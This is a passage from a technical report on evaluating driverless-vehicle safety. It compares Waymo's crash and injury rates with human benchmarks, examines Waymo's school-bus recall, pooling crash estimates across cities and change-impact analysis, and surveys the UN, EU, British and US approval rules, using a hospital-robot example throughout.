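|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident left after screening | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

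Newspaper stories that add up every report a robotaxi company files use the figures in the top row. The other two rows are fairer but depend on judgement. Waymo's rate would rise to the human rate only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly dismissed 139 (45%) of the 308 incidents they judged too minor. Errors on that scale seem very unlikely with three people checking each other's work.

Some of the reports mention police involvement, which provides another way to test the threshold. Across all companies, the police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of the 372 incidents involved the police. Counting those instead of the researchers' 64 would give 1.66 per million miles, 59% below the human rate. This measure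 may overstate Waymo's rate relative to the human one, since people are probably quicker to call the police when the other car has no driver.

Another weakness, which no reader can fix, is that the companies write the reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a large language model to code the same kind of report and found that 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury and 17.9% of those with a deployed airbag looked too minor to report because the description never mentioned the injury or the airbag. The model's coding also tended to match the company's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had done the striking, but the model coded it that way in only seven. Human readers may be less swayed by the company's account than a model, but they have to work from the same text.

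A company can also leave important details out of its crash reports. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to fully report the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo argues that omissions are highly unlikely for injuries and airbag deployments because its sensors record every crash and the regulator can act against a company that hides one. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but outsiders can't check it from the published data.

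A hospital using robots alongside porters would have the same problem. A robot's bumper would log every brush against a trolley, but a porter who clips one usually wouldn't report it. If the robots logged 2,000 contacts in a year and the porters reported 15, the difference would reflect reporting habits rather than safety. A better comparison would be to film the same corridors before and after the robots arrive and count the contacts that make somebody stumble.

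### Which human drivers to compare with

The two studies treat unreported human crashes differently. IIHS removed Waymo's minor crashes and left the human count unchanged. Waymo keeps every reported injury and raises the human benchmark, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. This adjustment increases the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's miles from about 696 to 1,024, and Waymo's estimated reduction from 74% to 82%.

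Waymo also weights the human rate by the areas its cars use, because they drive more than most people do in the dense parts of a city, which have more crashes per mile. IIHS used each whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland. Comparing the two sets of injury rates, all per million miles, shows where this makes a difference. Waymo's figures run through June 2026, and the IIHS figures cover the years up to 2024.

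| City | Waymo cars | Waymo's human benchmark | The same without the 32% correction | Human rate from IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the benchmarks are almost identical once the correction for unreported crashes is removed. In San Francisco, Waymo's is 3.6 times higher than the IIHS's. Waymo's is probably more accurate there, because crowded city streets are a poor match for suburbs across the bay. The IIHS figure may also be too low because many Californian crash records had no coordinates and the researchers had to match them by place name. But the choice of benchmark alone can change the estimated advantage from modest to enormous, and San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes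 that Waymo says it has avoided.

Even if a sceptic excludes San Francisco, Waymo's own figures show reductions in injury crashes of 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reductions are 58% and 49%.

An even harsher test uses the IIHS human rates in all four cities and counts every injury that Waymo reports, however minor. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 379 injury crashes over the miles that Waymo drove in those cities. Waymo had about 176, fewer than half as many, even though the benchmark and the reporting rules both put it at a disadvantage. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers whichever method is used, though the size of the gap varies.

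Both benchmarks describe the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for judging how a city's injuries change when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but a weaker one for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as it should. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a deployment safe. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs. Their actual rate can't be measured because nobody records how many miles they drive, and Waymo gives this as its reason for leaving the comparison out of its published record.

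### Empty cars, slow roads and missing freeways

Robotaxis often drive empty on their way to a passenger or a charger, and a crash on such a trip can't injure anyone inside the robotaxi. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Someone was or may have been injured in six of those 31 crashes and in 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers.

If the empty cars had injured people as often as the occupied ones did, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's rate would have been 66% below the human one instead of 75%. Jang finds that empty vehicles have a larger effect on severity across several companies. Among crashes serious enough to enter that comparison, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% when the automated vehicle had passengers, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in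 severity.

Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as its injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't produce most of the advantage. But empty miles do reduce the benefit per passenger mile. If half of a fleet's miles are empty, it drives two miles for every mile it carries somebody, so an 82% reduction per vehicle mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile, compared with a person who drives straight from home to work.

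The comparison may also favour Waymo because its cars drive on slower roads. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can work out how much of the difference in injuries comes from slower roads. Night driving may partly offset this bias. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars do more of their driving at night, when human crash rates are higher.

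Neither comparison includes freeways. IIHS left them out because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the study, and Waymo leaves them out because its cars have driven few miles there. Since each comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, the ratios are fair for city streets. They don't apply to freeways, where the human drivers in the study had 22% of their crashes and where California barred Waymo's driverless cars in November.

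### The crashes that remain

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies widely by type of crash. At human rates, its cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had two injury crashes with no other road user involved, against an expected 72. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the human rate, at 88 against an expected 169, and now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

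Jang's study compares 828 automated-vehicle incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes to find which types of crash are unusually common or rare among automated vehicles. The method doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which incidents are counted. For single-vehicle crashes, the range is 0.19 to 0.56.

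This fits Waymo's results well, although the finding on turns is less secure than the other because it depends on how the language model classified the crashes. The analysis also uses shares of crashes rather than crash rates, so a fleet that crashed ten times as often as people, with the same mix of crashes as Waymo's, would look identical.

In rear-end crashes, human drivers are by definition about as likely to hit another vehicle as to be hit. Driverless vehicles rear-end another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they are rear-ended. Without the dominant operator, the figure is 14, with a very wide interval. The IIHS study found the same pattern. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, based on two crashes. They were rear-ended only 40% less often than human drivers, and that difference could be due to chance.

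Robotaxis may be hit from behind simply because a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it. If the cause were robotaxis often braking abruptly and surprising the drivers behind them, other drivers should hit them more often than they hit each other, and the records suggest the opposite. The cause matters for the safety argument because better software can prevent crashes that the robotaxi causes, but can at best make many of those caused by other people less severe.

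Results for crash types with few cases are less settled. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', yet Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have. The IIHS figure is based on only three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Companies must also report very minor contacts with cyclists that would never appear in police records. Waymo's figure deserves more weight because it is based on nine crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

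### Harms that crash rates leave out

Waymo's crash rate covers only crashes in which something touches its car. Waymo has a good reason for this rule, since police data treat human drivers the same way, but the rule can leave out injuries that a robotaxi contributes to. For example, if a robotaxi stops in a cycle lane and a cyclist swerves round it into a van, the comparison with human drivers doesn't include the cyclist's injury.

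Crash and injury rates don't count a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for four minutes, though it may do more harm than one that dents a bumper. They also leave out cars that trap a fire engine or block a junction and delay several hundred people, as well as near misses. The closed-lane entries that led to California's freeway ban caused no reported collisions, so injury records for those roads would not have shown a problem until somebody was hurt.

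An injury rate also gives the same weight to every injury above its threshold. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. The child had minor injuries, so the crash counts the same as one that left a passenger with a sore neck, although investigators will want to know whether the car should have been going more slowly.

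The hospital would need to count each type of harm that involves no contact separately and divide each count by its own measure of exposure. For example, it would divide late deliveries by all deliveries, and incidents of blocked emergency teams by all emergency calls.

### What other operators publish

Calculating an injury rate requires both the number of injuries and the miles driven, but US rules require companies to report only the injuries. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage by city. In the study years, IIHS also found 50 Cruise crashes, 10 Zoox crashes and 10 crashes at other companies that a person might have reported to the police. It could not calculate crash rates for these companies because they did not publish the mileage it needed.

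Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, shows why outsiders shouldn't assume that other companies are as safe as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the two companies in San Francisco, using mileage that Cruise had to report to a California regulator. Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise crashed considerably more often over about 750,000. The two companies were operating at around the same time, and a combined "robotaxi" average would have hidden the difference between them.

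Driverless trucks on public roads are subject to the same federal reporting order, so their crashes become public, but companies don't have to publish their mileage. A truck company would also need its own benchmark, based on data from human truck drivers on the same freeways, because Waymo's covers passenger vehicles on city streets.

The order doesn't cover delivery drones or robots in warehouses and hospitals, because they aren't vehicles on public roads. A workplace may keep accident records, but they will rarely show how many hours the robots worked near people, which is the relevant measure of exposure. A manufacturer that announces ten million completed deliveries has reported exposure but not injuries.

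The hospital can solve part of this by contract. It could require the robot's maker to disclose, for every site and quarter, the deliveries made, the hours its robots spent within three metres of people, the software version, and each injury or emergency stop. Waymo lets researchers download its mileage and a list of the crashes behind each percentage, so outsiders can rerun the comparison with their own benchmark. A hospital could ask a robot maker for the same kind of data, with patients' names removed.

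## Carrying evidence over to new software and new places

A fleet's record describes software it has already run in places where it has already operated, but a developer has to decide whether to deploy the next release or expand to the next city. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles span several years and many releases, but they don't test a release still in development or streets its cars have never driven.

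To decide how much of its safety record still applies after a change in software or location, a developer has to work out what the change affects and how much accident rates differ between releases and places. Keeping the whole record would assume that no change made anything worse, but starting over at every update would discard most of the evidence.

### Tracing what a change affects

Change-impact analysis traces the effects of a change through the safety case. The developer lists the ODD entries the change alters, the hazards that depend on those entries, the claims that address those hazards, and the tests that support those claims. The developer then repeats each test or explains why the old result still holds.

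Suppose a second hospital buys the robots and has ramps with a 4% slope, where the current ODD allows up to 2%. One affected hazard is a robot stopping too late on the way down. The safety case includes the claim that the robot stops within 0.25 metres from 1.0 m/s, braking at 2 m/s². On a 4% downhill slope, gravity reduces that deceleration to about 1.6 m/s², so the robot needs 0.31 metres. The developer must repeat the stopping tests on a ramp or lower the speed there, but can keep the test results on whether the gripper drops containers.

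On a large system nobody can do this from memory. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a way to automate part of the work. The method is meant for cases where a company widens a small ODD over time, takes a system from Japan to Europe, or moves a warehouse vehicle onto public roads, where different standards apply. Engineers build a model of the environment and link each element in it to the hazard analyses, fault trees and safety requirements that depend on it. To compare two environments, they assign the elements of both to shared abstract concepts, such as "Humans at Risk". A program then follows the links and lists the requirements that need attention.

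The program can follow only the links that somebody recorded. The abstract concepts also need care, because "human at risk" covers both a warehouse worker and a frail patient, and a requirement that protects one may not protect the other. Fraunhofer IESE has refined the method with industrial customers and sells it as a service, but gives no figures for how many affected requirements the program misses.

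Some changes affect how a system operates without changing its ODD, so a developer also needs a concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use and manage the system. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells help with such documents, recommends writing one that covers topics such as how trips start, what remote assistants do and how large the service will become. If the hospital cuts its night staff from six people to two, the robot's ODD stays the same, but a robot stuck in front of a lift will wait longer for somebody to push it out.

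The effects of a change are harder to trace in learned software than in a building. In an ordinary program, engineers can list the functions that call the code they changed. Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so every claim that depends on the network's output may be affected. For the hospital robot, that could be nearly every claim except those about a laser scanner wired directly to the brakes.

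The developer can still save effort by replaying old camera recordings through both versions. If the versions give different commands on 2,000 of a million recorded trips, engineers can study those 2,000. But people in the recordings reacted to what the old version did, so the developer has to restage the most worrying cases to learn what would happen with the new one. Comparing commands also misses mistakes that both versions make, as they might with an infusion line.

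### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes led the system to classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car then drove past the bus.

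The feature that caused the cars to move existed before the release, so a trace that stopped at the code Waymo's engineers had edited would have missed the problem. To catch it, the trace would have had to continue from the prediction method to the obstruction feature, and from there to the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first event it knows of happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

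The update dealt with one cause, but there seem to have been others. Atlanta's school district counted six incidents, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), but its count starts in May, three months before the faulty release.

One case after the update involved human error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. The investigation is still open, but correcting how the software judges obstruction would not stop an assistant from giving a wrong answer.

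By then Waymo had already vouched for the update, saying on 5 December 2025 that its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

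The road record could not yet support that much confidence. Up to 20 November, Waymo's cars had committed about 1.5 school-bus violations a week in Austin. By the zero-event bound, it would take two school weeks without a violation to show that the rate had fallen at all, and 20 to show that it had fallen by 90%. When Waymo made its statement, less than three weeks, including Thanksgiving week, had passed since it finished the update. Waymo may have had better evidence from tests or from other cities, but in its recall report it mentions only a "successful validation" and doesn't say how many stopped school buses its cars had met.

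On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

The update could have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period is much longer. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update and 30 in the 18 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by a quarter, although 60% of the incidents came later. NHTSA's finding does show that the update didn't remove the problem.

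Waymo's reply is fairly strong evidence that something after the November update reduced violations. Allowing for the summer holiday, there were roughly 20 school weeks between March and the query, and at the old Austin rate there would have been about 30 violations in that city alone. Chance can't explain a fall from 30 to none. A change in how often schools and police issue citations could explain part of it, since the first known event in the recall report led to no citation. The months without violations also reflect Waymo's software and procedures since March, so they are poor evidence for the November update, which had already been in service for four months when they began.

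A fix changes the software, so it needs its own trace and tests. Waymo ran into this problem again in 2026, when its cars went back into closed freeway lanes after a fix. For the school buses, a good set of tests would replay the original events and then cover other ways the same hazard could arise. In the incident that led to NHTSA's investigation, for example, the car came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. The tests should also include wrong answers from remote assistants. After release, Waymo could count violations per stopped school bus, which would let outsiders compare one version with the next.

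### Borrowing evidence from other cities

Even when a developer knows what has changed, it still has to estimate how often accidents will happen in the new city. That city's record is too short to be reliable, and the average across all cities doesn't reflect the differences between them. Partial pooling combines the two, giving the city's own record more weight as it grows. Insurers have set prices this way since the 1960s.

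Doyeon Jang applies the method to robotaxis in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, using data on 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo doesn't publish mileage for exactly those months, so Jang uses the company's announcements to estimate it at 116 million miles. The data include minor crashes and crashes that other drivers caused, so the crash rates are far higher than the injury rates for the same cars.

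| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own record | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The rest of the weight goes to the overall rate of 5.6 crashes per million miles. The weights depend on mileage, and a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record gets half the weight.

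Jang also derives a weight that depends on the number of crashes:

Z = Eλτ² / (Eλτ² + 1)

Here Z is the weight on the city's own record, from 0 to 1. E is the city's exposure in millions of miles and λ is its crash rate per million miles, so Eλ is its number of crashes. τ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the cities' true rates, which measures how much those rates differ. If τ is 0.2, about two-thirds of cities have a rate within roughly 20% of the typical one.

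With 20 crashes and a τ of 0.2, Eλτ² is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and Z is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The formula applies this weight to the logarithms of the rates. If the 20 crashes happened in 2 million miles, the city's own rate is 10 crashes per million miles. If the typical rate is 5, the combined estimate is 5 × 2^0.44, or about 6.8.

The two ways of calculating the weight can give very different results. Jang's fitted value for the spread between cities is about 0.38, though it is very uncertain. With that value, the formula gives Austin's 74 crashes a weight of about 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the table. The main reason is probably that the formula treats chance as the only source of error in a city's record, while the mileage method also allows for changes in the city's rate between quarters and software versions. If the rate changes a lot, last year's crashes are a poor guide to next year's,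 however many there were. The public data don't show how far each version drove, so we can't use them to determine how much the rate changes.

Pooling lowers Austin's estimated crash rate from 10.2 to 6.1. Either weight suits an insurer better than a safety board, because an insurer that charges too little in one city can make up the loss in another, but a lower crash rate in Phoenix does not reduce the risk to people in Austin. A safety case should therefore show the city's own rate beside the combined one, and explain any large gap before relying on the lower figure.

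### Why similarity needs more cities

It seems better to borrow more evidence from cities that resemble the new one. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 patches, each about 460 metres across, and described each patch by its roads, junctions, land use, population, commuting habits and past crashes. Jang then trained a neural network to place two patches close together if human drivers crash about equally often in both. On the resulting similarity scale, where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Austin scores 0.91 with Phoenix.

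The Austin score already gives some reason for doubt, because Austin's crash rate in the table is 3.5 times Phoenix's. Part of that gap probably comes from the mileage estimate. Jang splits the miles among cities by each city's share since Waymo's service began, which understates Austin's mileage because most of the driving there is recent. After correcting for this with the earlier mileage in the IIHS study, Austin's rate is still about twice Phoenix's.

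To test the idea, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Partial pooling did far better than a single rate for all cities. Adding the learned similarity did not improve the predictions further, and the small differences between the pooled models varied between runs.

Four cities are too few to settle the question, because each city gives only one result, however many crashes it records. When Jang simulated data in which the learned similarity did govern crash rates, about a quarter of the four-city tests still showed no benefit from it. With about twelve cities, a single test would favour the learned similarity over a simpler measure 80% of the time. That is a best case, since it assumes that the similarity is right. The data for a larger test may be nearly available. Jang's source lists Waymo crashes in nine more metropolitan areas, though some have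 only a few, and the main thing missing is reliable mileage for these areas.

Jang also predicts crash rates for cities where the model has no crash data. The middle estimates are 0.98 crashes per million miles for Denver (95% interval 0.20 to 3.9) and 1.18 for Boston (0.14 to 8.3). The wide intervals are appropriate, but the middle estimates look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.9. This is probably because the formula for a new city omits the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by roughly six for the version behind about 99% of the crashes. Including that effect would raise the estimates to about 6 for Denver and 7 for Boston, close to the rates for the cities in the table.

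### Hazards that no earlier place had

Partial pooling measures how much the earlier places differ from each other and assumes that the next one will differ from them by a similar amount. This assumption fails if the new place has a hazard that none of the others had. Jang acknowledges that the similarity measure, which was trained on crashes by human drivers, may miss conditions that are difficult only for automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

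In a hospital, for example, an MRI scanner's magnet is always on and can pull a steel robot towards it. If no earlier hospital let robots near a scanner, the fleet's record contains no magnet accidents, and the pooled rate doesn't account for that risk. The new hospital could still look familiar because its mix of corridors, wards and patients is similar, so someone has to survey the building to find the hazard.

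The developer should therefore trace the changes first and use pooled rates only for hazards that the old and new places share. It can also keep a record of its surveys. If each of the last five hospitals had a serious hazard that nobody had listed, the sixth will probably have one too, and the developer should plan a longer trial with attendants there.

### A second hospital and a new policy

Suppose the second hospital has steeper ramps, lifts with touch panels, a large ward for elderly patients and an MRI scanner. The developer has also trained a new policy for the robot's arm. A change-impact analysis might produce this list.

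| Change | Evidence to keep | Evidence to repeat or add |
|---|---|---|
| Ramps of up to 4% | Stopping tests on level floors | Stopping and parking on the ramp with a full load and worn wheels |
| Lifts with touch panels | Cupboard tests | Tests of the arm on the panels |
| More frail patients | Detection tests, if they included people with walking frames | The share of collisions that cause a fall |
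| MRI scanner | None | A forbidden zone on the map, and tests that a lost robot stays out of it |
| New arm policy | Tests of a laser scanner wired to the brakes | Every test of the arm, and the detection tests if the arm and wheels share a network |

The developer should avoid making both changes at once. If the robots arrive at the second hospital with the new policy and bump into people more often, nobody will know whether the building or the software caused the increase. A better plan is to send the old policy to the second hospital and try the new one on half of the robots at the first, where both halves work in the same corridors among the same patients.

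That comparison is fair but slow. If the fleet bumps into 20 people a year, each half should account for about 10. If the new policy doubles the rate, its half would bump into about 20 people in a year against 10 for the other half, a difference that only just passes a significance test at the 5% level. The developer would learn faster from near misses recorded by ceiling cameras and from staged tests of both policies.

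Meanwhile, the old policy starts work at the second hospital. Suppose 100 robots bump into 10 people there in the first three months. That is 20 collisions per 100,000 hours, compared with 10 at the first hospital. If the developer takes the first hospital's rate as typical and sets τ at 0.2, Z is 0.29 and the estimate for the second hospital is about 12 per 100,000 hours. If τ is 0.7, meaning that hospitals commonly differ by a factor of two, Z is 0.83 and the estimate is about 18.

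The developer can't calculate τ from a single earlier hospital, so choosing it is a judgement, like choosing the Bayesian priors for injury rates. The smaller value would make a doubled rate look like an increase of about a fifth. Unless the developer has a good reason to think that hospitals are alike, it should act on the higher figure and find out why the bumps are happening. The formula also doesn't help with serious injuries until one has occurred, because Eλ and therefore Z are zero until then, however many hours the robots have worked.

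Even if both trials go well, the new policy will not have been tested in the second hospital. It may work well with the first hospital's cupboards and on level floors but spill a container when the robot stops on a ramp. The developer could start with 10 robots and attendants in the second hospital, and keep the old policy installed so that staff can switch back the same day.

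## How regulators approve systems and watch them in service

So far the hospital and the developer have settled everything between themselves. A company with a driverless car also has to satisfy public authorities. Some examine the car before it goes on sale, while others step in only after something has gone wrong. Since June 2026 they have been able to use a common set of UN rules.

### One set of rules, two votes

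On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the same rules for automated driving systems under two international agreements. The rules are Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 agreement. As CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains, members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicles without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

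Regulation No. 185 will take effect on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object, which means at least 13 of the 62. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to object, and the regulation takes effect on the day it counts as adopted. The members that voted in June were unanimous. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month for the rules to enter into force, which was wrong for this regulation.

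The global technical regulation doesn't bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start that process, and one that decides it can't adopt the text must explain why in writing. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its own rules. China has already published a mandatory national standard, on 30 July, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

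### What the manufacturer has to show

According to Sidley, the draft that UN experts approved in January requires the manufacturer to state the ODD, including its geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures by which it controls risk from development until after deployment. Its own staff and outsiders must both audit this system regularly. The vehicle must record safety-related data in a standard format that others can retrieve.

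The safety case connects these parts and has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and explain their limits. An authority can question the evidence and ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The rules contain few numbers. They require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no clause sets a maximum crash rate. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The last amendments before the vote changed the fallback and data-recording requirements, but otherwise mostly tidied numbering and brackets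 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

The general concept is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this comparison is a reasonable foundation but needs objective criteria. The objection is sound, because two engineers could agree that a careful driver slows down near a school and still disagree about whether 20 or 25 mph is slow enough.

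Guidance dated 13 November is meant to fill some of these gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it explains how to apply the rules to particular vehicles, what evidence to supply and how to structure a safety case, and is meant to help authorities in different countries apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the May draft included thresholds for the events that manufacturers must report, but no new obligations. Authorities can therefore still interpret the regulation differently.

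Some important matters are still open. The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" where SAE uses "minimal risk condition". In September, Britain listed unresolved questions about how to define this condition and what a system must do after reaching it. Britain has also suggested possible requirements for a system that doesn't receive expected remote help. Japan wants the drafters to consider end-to-end driving systems, because investigators may struggle to reproduce these systems' failures or find the causes.

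### Approval before sale

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for fully automated vehicles well before the UN vote. As first issued, it covered vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The application must describe the ODD, the fallback, the acceptance criteria and the evidence of compliance. Assessors audit the safety management system and the manufacturer's safety concept, and the procedure also includes tests.

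The European regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. ISO 26262 defines it by reference to society's moral concepts. A robotaxi that halves total injuries but often hits cyclists could pass the European test and arguably fail ISO's. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) stresses that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk.

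Member states can still regulate a vehicle's use in traffic and in local transport services after it receives European approval, so that approval alone doesn't determine where it may operate. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, likewise proposes one approval for the vehicle and another for its deployment in the expected surroundings. A hospital should also approve a robot and its deployment separately, since a robot that is well designed for level floors may be unsuitable for a ward with ramps.

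Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once a vehicle has ordinary type approval, the Secretary of State must separately decide whether it can drive itself safely and legally, guided by a statement of safety principles. The Act also requires the government to assess the fleet's performance every year, and provides for enforcement powers and independent investigations. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes the same standard as the UN rules, that of a careful and competent driver.

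The department calls this a higher standard than the average driver's. It rejects an even higher one partly because industry told it that nobody had defined such a standard or could measure it. But the careful and competent driver has no agreed crash rate either. In workshops for the department, members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and described such a driver by behaviour rather than statistics. British agencies have been turning the idea into a list of behaviours that an assessor can observe, but the list won't show how many crashes to expect.

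### American self-certification

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and violations afterwards. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective. None yet tests how well an automated system drives, so a company can add such a system to an ordinary compliant car without federal approval of how it drives.

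The federal government gets involved earlier if the car has no controls for a human. Many standards assume a driver, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's study of how 81 of them apply to unconventional designs. In August 2025 the agency exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, from some standards so that the company could demonstrate it on public roads. Carrying paying passengers requires a different kind of exemption, for which NHTSA has issued interim guidance.

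Oddly, a company must therefore ask permission to omit a brake pedal but not to deploy software that fails to recognise smoke. Consumer Reports wants exemptions to be limited and based on evidence, and worries that a broad finding of "overall safety" could replace standards that NHTSA can enforce.

Federal rules on how automated vehicles drive are still some way off. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its guidance, which will be voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and driverless deployment. Comments are due by July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace today's state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

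Until then, states decide much of what happens on their roads. California requires permits for testing and deployment, which allowed its DMV to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Consumer Reports argues that states should keep such powers. The freeway ban supports this argument because there was no federal approval to withdraw.

| Authority | Before deployment | In service |
|---|---|---|
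| European Union | Approves the vehicle type after an audit and tests | Receives in-use data from the manufacturer |
| Britain, under the 2024 Act | Approves the type, then authorises self-driving | Monitors data, enforces the rules and reviews the fleet every year |
| US federal government | Relies on the manufacturer's certificate, except for exemptions | Collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls |
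| California | Issues permits for testing and deployment | Can restrict or suspend a permit |

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's main source of routine data is its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and of cars with advanced driver assistance. NHTSA needs separate federal approval to collect this information. In March 2026, its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) asked for comments on extending that approval with modifications. A later notice instead requests a three-year "reinstatement", a term that normally means the old approval has expired. According to NHTSA, the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus reporting on safety-critical information.

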